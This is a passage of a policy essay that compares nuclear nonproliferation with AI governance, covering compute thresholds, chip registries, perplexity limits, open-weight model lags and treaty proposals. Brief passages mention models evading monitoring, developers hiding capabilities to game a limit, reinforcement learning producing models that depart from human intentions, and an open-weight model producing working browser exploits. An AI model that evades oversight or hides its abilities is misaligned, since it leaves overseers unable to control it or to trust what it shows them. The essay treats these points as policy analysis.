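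In 2024 Belfield expected the legal threshold to rise over time, so that it would still cover only a few frontier systems. Anthropic now wants it to fall. A rising threshold suits regulators who want to watch the leading developers, while a falling one suits those who want to catch every model above a given level of danger. The IAEA has never had to choose between these aims, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall tenfold in a few years.

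### Where compute differs from plutonium

Hatz found that writers who compare nuclear technology with AI often treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. In one respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because it can keep making the dangerous product, which for a chip is a model's weights. Inspectors can still measure a stock of plutonium a month later, but a training run leaves no such material behind, so an inspector who arrives afterward has to rely on records.

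The compute needed for a given ability also falls as developers find better methods. Epoch AI tries to separate this effect from that of using more compute by combining models' capability scores with data on their training compute. Suppose the requirement halves every eight months. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take 10^25 in a little over two years. The 20,000 chips in the example could train it in two weeks, and 2,000 chips could do it in five months.

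Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, so their treaty would restrict research on better training methods as well as training itself. It would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Verifying limits on research is much harder than auditing a plutonium store, because a useful idea may fit in a short file and many researchers work on efficiency for innocent reasons.

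Chips, like uranium, have innocent uses. But reactor fuel at 5 percent enrichment must be enriched further before it can go into a bomb, while a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without moving any equipment. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based second stage of training, makes the two activities harder to tell apart because the model has to produce huge numbers of answers, as it does when it serves customers.

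A developer could also spread training over several sites to avoid building one conspicuous data centre. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less attractive. The draft treaty is meant to close this loophole by banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

Even that strict limit leaves some room to cheat. At 40 percent utilisation, one permitted group of 16 chips would pass the treaty's monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the banned level. Twenty groups working together could reach that level in three months, if the slow connections between them caused no delay. Their 320 chips would be worth about $10 million, and a company or a small state could probably hide them.

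Hiding a frontier run this way would be much harder. To perform the 6 × 10^25 operations in the example, a developer would have to connect 1,250 groups of 16 chips and keep them all secret. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used distributed training across three continents to build a model with ten billion parameters, but this took only around 6 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the example's total. Distributed training requires the developer to buy as many chips as training at one site would, so it evades inspectors who look for large buildings more easily than those who track chips from the factory.

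A model can become more capable after its main training run. Developers can improve it through reinforcement learning, give it software tools or let it compute for longer before it answers. Other people who have the weights can make some of these improvements too, so a compute count that stops when the developer finishes training will miss what they add.

Finally, model weights can be stolen by copying them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium reduces the closing stock by 8 kilograms, but copying a model leaves the stock unchanged, so the IAEA's basic sum would not reveal the theft. Inspectors might still find evidence of it in network logs. With an open-weight model, there is nothing to guard because anyone can download the weights.

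### What inspectors could still check

Large numbers of chips need a lot of electricity. With cooling and other equipment, each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster in the example needs about 28 megawatts, as much as about 20,000 American homes. Belfield projected in 2024 that a leading training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations and 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. A site like that would be easy to spot. But many ordinary data centres use 28 megawatts, and if good models need less compute, the sites used to train them will stand out less.

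The supply of new chips is easier to watch because few factories make them. Belfield proposes to start with a unique number for each advanced chip and a registry of who owns it. Owners would have to report sales, and auditors would make random checks, much as the IAEA follows material from one plant to another. Later chips would carry features that help verify how their owners use them. Only countries whose regulation met the standards of a new International AI Agency could import advanced chips.

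One technique he describes would let an auditor test a data centre without seeing its customers' data. The auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, so the owner cannot predict which chip will be tested next. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with a training run its owner has not declared. The auditor learns only whether each tested chip was free.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would also have to find the chips already in use. They suggest that governments combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power consumption data and surprise inspections. At first, the treaty would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, because the tamper-resistant devices that could replace inspectors still need development.

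So far companies have built only parts of such a system. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed software to estimate a chip's location from how long its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it. The software could help catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported chips. But a chip's location does not show what it is computing, and no international agency yet inspects AI data centres.

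The proposals also differ widely in how much influence they would give middle powers. In the draft treaty, the United States and China are the first members of an executive council that could later admit others with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can act quickly. Most middle powers would be inspected but have little say, unlike the non-nuclear states on the IAEA's board.

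Belfield would instead build his agency from the network of government testing institutes, which includes Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. These institutes would evaluate models together, agree on safeguards and then try out inspections of data centres. A middle power could offer its own data centres for the first trials even if it had no frontier model, and it might gain influence over the inspection methods, as West Germany did through Karlsruhe.

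The case for including middle powers strengthens as training becomes more efficient. The G7 countries other than the United States have about 79,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times what the example requires. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. An agreement that inspected only American and Chinese data centres would miss any in other countries.

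### Perplexity as another yardstick

If compute is becoming a poor guide to ability, regulators could try to measure the model instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a measure that developers already use during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the actual next token a probability of *p*, its loss at that point is −ln *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

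Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

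Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a better method and trains a stronger model on the same chips, perplexity falls but the compute total doesn't change. A commenter whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137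 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by training a model in a way that worsens its loss but not its abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but catching subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

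His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence on how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this applies to the leading American companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies under a limit would probably put more effort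 into the methods still open to them.

Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be better than nothing. They expect that a third party could make a shared test dataset fairly easily and that companies could close loopholes as they appeared. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. A company that later abandoned the limit could use all those discoveries at once, and a thief could pass them to a competitor. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress on pretraining methods too, which brings back the problem of inspecting research.

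Kaplan would track loss alongside what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention paid to how much of the work of developing new models AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

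Perplexity and the share of research done by AI probably track danger more closely than a count of chips, but they are harder for a foreign government to check. It could learn a good deal about a company's chips from factory records, customs data and electricity use, even if the company refused to help. To verify the other two measures, it would need access to unreleased models and internal records, which either the company or Washington could refuse.

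## Downloadable models and the value of privileged access

Inspectors might one day stop a developer from training a dangerous model, but they can do nothing about a model that anyone can already download. The availability of such models is partly good for middle powers, because a government that loses access to American models can turn to open-weight ones, the best of which were about three months behind in December 2026. Britain had no such alternative when the United States ended nuclear cooperation with it in 1946.

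Privileged access to American AI is worth less if downloadable models are nearly as good. But downloadable models are further behind in cyber security than in other areas, and most of the best ones come from Chinese companies that could stop releasing them.

### Blueprints and finished models

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project that showed which methods of producing fissile material had worked. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs supplied secret details. From the 1950s, governments also taught reactor technology openly through civil aid programmes.

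Neither a bomb design nor a research reactor was enough on its own to give a country a bomb. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb by mid-1945 but did not test one until August 1949, because it first had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium. Canada gave India a research reactor that started up in 1960, and India used plutonium from it in a nuclear test in 1974. India was not trying to build a bomb for all of those 14 years, but it still needed a reprocessing plant as well as the reactor to obtain the plutonium.

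Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the finished capability without having to train anything. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so that anyone could run it independently (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). Running a model still requires chips. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have enough memory to hold them. A university could afford that, though serving a whole country would take far more chips.

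AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their own work and rely on them, because the developer cannot change or withdraw them. By releasing the weights, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or fix the model's safeguards, which anyone with the weights can remove.

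### How far behind are they?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how much earlier a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. Raschka does this with the Progress Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

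The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Raschka compares Kimi only with closed models that the public could use, so the lag behind the companies' internal models may be larger.

Epoch AI uses its own general index, which combines many tests. It also has a separate index for cyber skills, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used in October. AISI's cyber estimate comes from 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The American testing institute CAISI has also assessed DeepSeek V4, according to Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East.

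| Who measured it | When (2026) | What they measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Spring | General ability | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

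Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may understate the lag.

The gap between Kimi and the best closed models also depends on when it is measured. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points on another measure, the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests in areas such as coding, physics and office work. When Kimi launched on 23 October, this put it three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, after several American launches, it was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed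 models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), so a minister still relying on the October scores would have thought the gap much smaller than it was.

Over a longer period, the gap seems to have narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures it on the Intelligence Index and reports that it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. AISI found that the gap narrowed less in cyber skills, where it had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

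### How much a few months matter

The importance of a lag depends on how fast AI is improving. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is:

*advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how efficiently AI models use computing power when they choose experiments in AI research. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, Kimi's 93-day lag means the leading model is about twice as efficient as Kimi. A lag of six and a half months, the middle of Barry's range for cyber skills, would make the leading model about 4.5 times as efficient. This second figure is only an illustration, because cyber skills may not improve at the same speed as research skills.

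METR, an independent evaluator, instead measures the length of task that a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The estimated task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. That is reassuring for this calculation, which needs only the doubling time and the lag. If the doubling time in the cyber example were 10 percent longer, the factor would fall from 4.5 to 3.9. But these measurements may become less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

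A model that is twice as capable isn't necessarily twice as useful. A hospital that wants AI to summarise letters may gain nothing from a better model once a free one does the job reliably. Yadav thinks Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, and that buyers mainly care about price once models reach that level. AISI compared pairs of models on cyber tasks that both always solved, and found that the open-weight models were much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

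Customers are responding to these prices. Yadav reports that Chinese models' share of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from less than 2 percent in October 2024 to over 45 percent in April 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the April figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

Even so, access to frontier models may still be worth a premium. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones. A country relying on open models could therefore get each ability cheaply, but always later than competitors with access to closed models.

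### A better fallback and a weaker threat

A middle power that lost access to every American model today would lose only the difference in capability between those models and the best open-weight one. That difference is small for much ordinary office work, so Washington gains less influence by threatening to withdraw access or promising to provide it.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the American company defended itself with help from GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the article, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

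In cyber security, free models can make privileged access more valuable, because attackers can download them too. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

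AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before open models give everyone similar abilities without safeguards. A country without access to Mythos loses those months of preparation but still faces the attackers once open models catch up. Britain's exclusion from American bomb designs did not have this effect, because the designs were not about to become available to criminals.

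Open-weight models also reduce the bargaining value of a country's own near-frontier model. Britain's hydrogen bomb impressed American officials partly because nobody gave such weapons away. If a government spends billions on a model only as good as the open-weight model Kimi, its negotiating partners can download an equivalent for free. The government could save most of that money by adapting an open-weight model, as Singapore has done with Alibaba's Qwen.

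The main reason to train a model anyway is trust. Yadav points out that companies that publish a model's weights usually keep its training data and methods secret, so a buyer cannot rule out hidden biases or a deliberate back door. He thinks middle powers are choosing between depending on American companies and depending on Chinese ones. These choices are not equally risky, because an American company can switch off a model it hosts, whereas a Chinese company that has published a model's weights can only withhold the next model.

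There is now an American alternative. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. Two days later, Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. A government that wanted to avoid Chinese models could use Ergo instead, but it would be about three months further behind.

### What stays closed

The most dangerous abilities have spread more slowly than general ones. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known weakness (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight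 model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

This advantage may not last. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But the model is still far better at hacking than the previous Kimi, which scored 33 percent. A stricter developer could hold back more hacking ability, which would be safer but would leave defenders in middle powers with a weaker tool.

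American companies may also find ways to stop others from copying their models. Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model, so a company can find and close accounts that send unusually many requests. It can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. A determined competitor can spread its requests over many accounts, but it can't distil a model it has no access to. Restricting Mythos to approved partners therefore protects it from distillation as well as from misuse. Outsiders don't know how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, so it is hard to say how far they would fall behind without it.

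American companies would still keep their large lead in compute. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. A developer that releases its weights sees much less of what its users do.

### Will China keep giving models away?

A downloaded model works indefinitely, but it does not improve by itself. If nobody released a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro for another year, its lag behind the leading model would grow from 93 days to 458. With ability doubling every three months, the leading model would by then be about 32 times as capable on this measure. Middle powers therefore need a steady supply of new models, and that supply depends mostly on a few Chinese companies and their government.

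Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, and claimed that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed too, so this is not clear evidence of a change in policy. But Chinese companies have an obvious reason to keep their best models closed as they catch up. Moonshot, for example, charges for access to Kimi, and anyone with the weights can run a competing service.

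The Chinese government is also taking more control. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Companies could get licences for open-source exports through a simpler procedure, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

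These exemptions suggest that the government wants to keep the influence it gains from open models. They protect models already downloaded better than future ones, because officials can still refuse a simplified licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

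Washington might try to reduce the use of Chinese models as well. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use them, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies like the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

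A ban of this kind would leave existing copies of Kimi intact, but a British or Japanese company that sells to the US government might have to stop using it, and allied governments would probably face questions about its use in their own hospitals and power grids. However, if the United States followed the chairs' advice on American open models, middle powers would gain a fallback that neither Beijing nor Washington could withdraw after release.

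### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sort possible futures by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. Their names for the four scenarios fit the possible combinations as follows:

| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

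In Chokepoint World, a few companies gain so much from their compute that nobody else can keep up. They learn to block distillation and protect their research, while export controls preserve the US lead in chips. National security agencies then push to restrict the best models. Carnegie sees the beginnings of this in the June 2026 order.

Nuclear lessons about privileged access apply best when that access gives a large advantage. After 1958 the difference between having a hydrogen bomb and not having one was enormous, and the technology changed slowly enough for American blueprints to stay useful for years. The closest match among the AI scenarios is probably Tiered Access, where an ally would be right to work hard for a formal agreement, backed by Congress, that put it in the top tier.

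In Chokepoint World the warning of 1946 still holds, because a cutoff would do an ally serious harm. The 1958 solution works less well, since a single delivery of designs or weights would soon be out of date. An ally would need a continuing right to new models, and would have to keep providing something the United States needed in return.

When privileged access offers only a small advantage over downloadable models, a country can get most of the benefit of AI without anyone's permission. It would gain more from chips, electricity and staff who know how to use the models than from a special relationship with Washington. If AI is also progressing fast, the danger is that the country's companies and public services adapt too slowly, and the history of atomic diplomacy offers little guidance on that problem.

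AI progress is fast in late 2026, but the premium on privileged access varies with the task. The world looks more like the Transform or Die scenario for routine office work and more like Chokepoint World for finding weaknesses in software, so a middle power has most reason to bargain for early access to the latter capability. The Carnegie authors expect that the world may move between scenarios. This could happen without any action by the United States. If Moonshot and its Chinese competitors stopped publishing their weights, access to American models would become more valuable within months.

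## Restraint and the threat to go elsewhere as bargaining tools

A country that could build a dangerous technology but chooses not to can use that restraint to bargain with the powers that fear it. West Germany never had a bomb, but American analysts estimated in 1966 that it could produce enough fissile material for one within two years, according to the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic “Defenseless”*. This position, which specialists call nuclear latency, gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea some bargaining power with the United States, though scholars disagree about how much Washington bargained and how much it just applied pressure.

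A middle power might try something similar with AI, by promising not to build certain models. It could also threaten to turn to China.

### What West Germany got

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons in West Germany. Schrafstetter's *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2004) describes this promise as a precondition for joining NATO and rearming. It did not cover weapons made abroad, and Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) notes that West Germany soon joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons together. Adenauer also hinted that the promise might expire. When John F. Kennedy asked him in November 1961 whether he still stood by it, Adenauer said he did, as long as "circumstances remain unchanged".

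This ambiguity worried American officials, and West German leaders sometimes took advantage of it. In the early 1960s the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Americans persisted with it partly because they feared what West Germany might do without it. West German ministers encouraged them by saying the fleet would help prevent "nationalistic adventures". But Britain and France disliked the plan, the Soviet Union campaigned against it, and the United States dropped it in 1964–65. West Germany instead got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons.

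West Germany also had American troops and a large number of American nuclear weapons on its soil, and it built up a civil nuclear industry that could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel by the mid-1970s. But it did not get progress on German reunification, which some American officials thought it wanted most. A US document at the National Security Archive attributes West Germany's reluctance to give up the bomb permanently to this lack of progress. Washington could not grant reunification without Moscow.

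### Bargain or coercion?

Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that American protection was not enough to stop West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and that the United States also had to threaten to abandon it. Kennedy told the British that he might think about "hauling out" of Europe if West Germany broke its 1954 promise, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*.

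In Gerzhoy's theory, such a threat works only if the ally depends on its protector and believes the protection will continue if it complies. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the account largely convincing. It helps explain why 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, since no ally could be sure the protection would last. But Miller asks why those countries did not foresee the pressure, and suggests it was because the United States had no reputation for punishing nuclear programmes until the 1970s.

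Lanoszka thinks American pressure had at most an indirect effect. An ally that wants a bomb because it fears abandonment will want one even more if its protector threatens to leave. The United States also needed West German money. Keeping American troops in West Germany cost $749 million in foreign exchange in 1962, and Washington wanted the West Germans to offset this by buying American arms. In return, Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister, asked for more influence over the nuclear weapons on West German soil.

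West Germany's reluctance to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty won it some changes to the treaty's text, though many West Germans thought they had no real choice but to join. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat who could not find one supporter of the treaty among the country's 50 or 60 leading politicians and officials. *The President's Trip to Germany* (1967), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records that Washington put several West German suggestions into the draft. West Germany signed in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc and had argued that this policy would not be credible unless West Germany signed. Foreign pressure probably made West German membership likely, while domestic politics decided when it happened.

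### Japan and South Korea

In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Satō, suggested to the American ambassador that Japan might need nuclear weapons too. The next month Lyndon Johnson assured him that Japan could rely on the American deterrent. Washington was fairly gentle with Japan afterwards. Lanoszka writes that, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons, Gerald Ford's administration did not push Japan as hard as it could have for clear promises. Japan kept its enrichment and reprocessing technology.

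South Korea's much weaker economy and less advanced nuclear programme made it easier to pressure. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States forced it to shut down its weapons programme and ratify the treaty. Its interest in nuclear weapons revived when Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that one solution would be to give South Korea the same nuclear protection as Japan, which baffled the ambassador because South Korea already had it. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but South Korea went on breaking safeguards rules into the early 1980s. When Lanoszka wrote in 2018, South Korea's agreements with Washington still ruled out reprocessing.

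The countries that Washington found hardest to coerce therefore got the best terms. South Korea kept its American troops but had to give up technology that Japan and West Germany could keep.

### The treaty as an exchange

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered a general version of these deals. Its members are either nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a device before 1967, or non-nuclear states, which make most of the promises:

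- Under Article II, non-nuclear states agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.
- Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
- Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

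Inspectors can check whether a country is complying with Articles II and III. It is much harder to tell when a country has broken Article IV or VI, because neither sets amounts or deadlines.

Many non-nuclear states consider Article VI broken. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War weapons, but all five recognised nuclear states are modernising their arsenals. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the five has joined it.

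Article IV has also drawn complaints. Supplier countries often refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to members that accept inspections. In 2008 they agreed to allow civil nuclear trade with India, which had tested bombs and never joined the treaty. Countries that had given up weapons in return for civil technology could reasonably ask what they had gained from their restraint.

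### Is there any AI restraint to sell?

Both superpowers wanted to prevent a West German bomb. Johnson warned the British prime minister in 1964 that if they failed to settle West Germany's status, a "little Hitler" might emerge there within a few years. Mistral's models do not cause such alarm. If France promised not to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would be giving up something no French company has done, and Washington would have little reason to offer anything in return. A European equivalent of Fable 5 would cause more alarm, but Washington could withhold the chips for it.

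Middle powers' restraint would matter more if dangerous systems came to need only a modest number of chips. If training keeps getting more efficient, 2,000 chips might eventually be enough to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, and many middle powers could obtain that many.

A Dutch promise not to build a frontier AI system would be worth little to Washington if dozens of other countries could build the same system. Many companies and universities could build it too, so the Dutch government would have to police every large data centre on its territory to keep its promise. Washington might also decide that it was cheaper to threaten these countries than to pay them, as it did with South Korea.

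A middle power's restraint would probably be worth most if the United States and China both paused AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Britain, France or Japan could then ruin the pause by continuing development, which would give both superpowers a reason to offer them something to stop.

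Middle powers may already have another kind of restraint to offer. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests that if the superpowers restrict their best models to trusted partners, a middle power will have to show that it can prevent leaks by securing its data centres, guarding model weights and enforcing export controls. A country can do this without a frontier model of its own. But it would also need to be hard to replace, because good security alone gives Washington no reason to share its models.

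### Proposals that copy the treaty

Several proposals would offer benefits in exchange for restraint in AI. Cullen O'Keefe, an AI policy researcher, named his 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" after Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's programme of civil nuclear aid.

| Proposal | What other states would do | What they would get | What could happen if they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Regulate frontier AI to an international agency's standards | Advanced chips, and a share in research and other benefits | No imports of advanced chips |
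| O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" | Regulate frontier AI and help stop outsiders from undercutting the rules | A share in the benefits of safe frontier AI | Controls on chips and cloud computing |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Stop large training runs and restrict some AI research | Security, AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the same limits on the United States and China | Sanctions, visa bans, chip controls and, if necessary, disruption of their AI projects |

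Belfield's offer would appeal to a country that now has trouble buying chips. Japan and the Netherlands can already buy them, so they would be accepting new duties mainly to keep what they have. He also suggests a better offer for allies, a joint project with the United States and private companies to train frontier models. If training becomes so efficient that many countries could build dangerous models, their restraint will be more valuable, but chips will be a weaker incentive because those countries will need fewer of them.

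O'Keefe pays more attention to countries that would otherwise miss out on AI's benefits. His promise to share those benefits resembles Article IV, and could lead to the same disappointment unless members agreed on how much to share.

The draft by Scher and colleagues improves on Article VI by having the United States and China stop large training runs at the start instead of promising to negotiate later. However, the ban would apply only to new training, so existing models could stay in use. The training run planned for Britain's Lumen Sovereign would exceed the limit, but American companies would keep models trained with far more compute. The 1968 treaty likewise favoured countries that had already tested a bomb. Scher and colleagues think the danger of human extinction justifies these drawbacks, but they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

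### Turning to China

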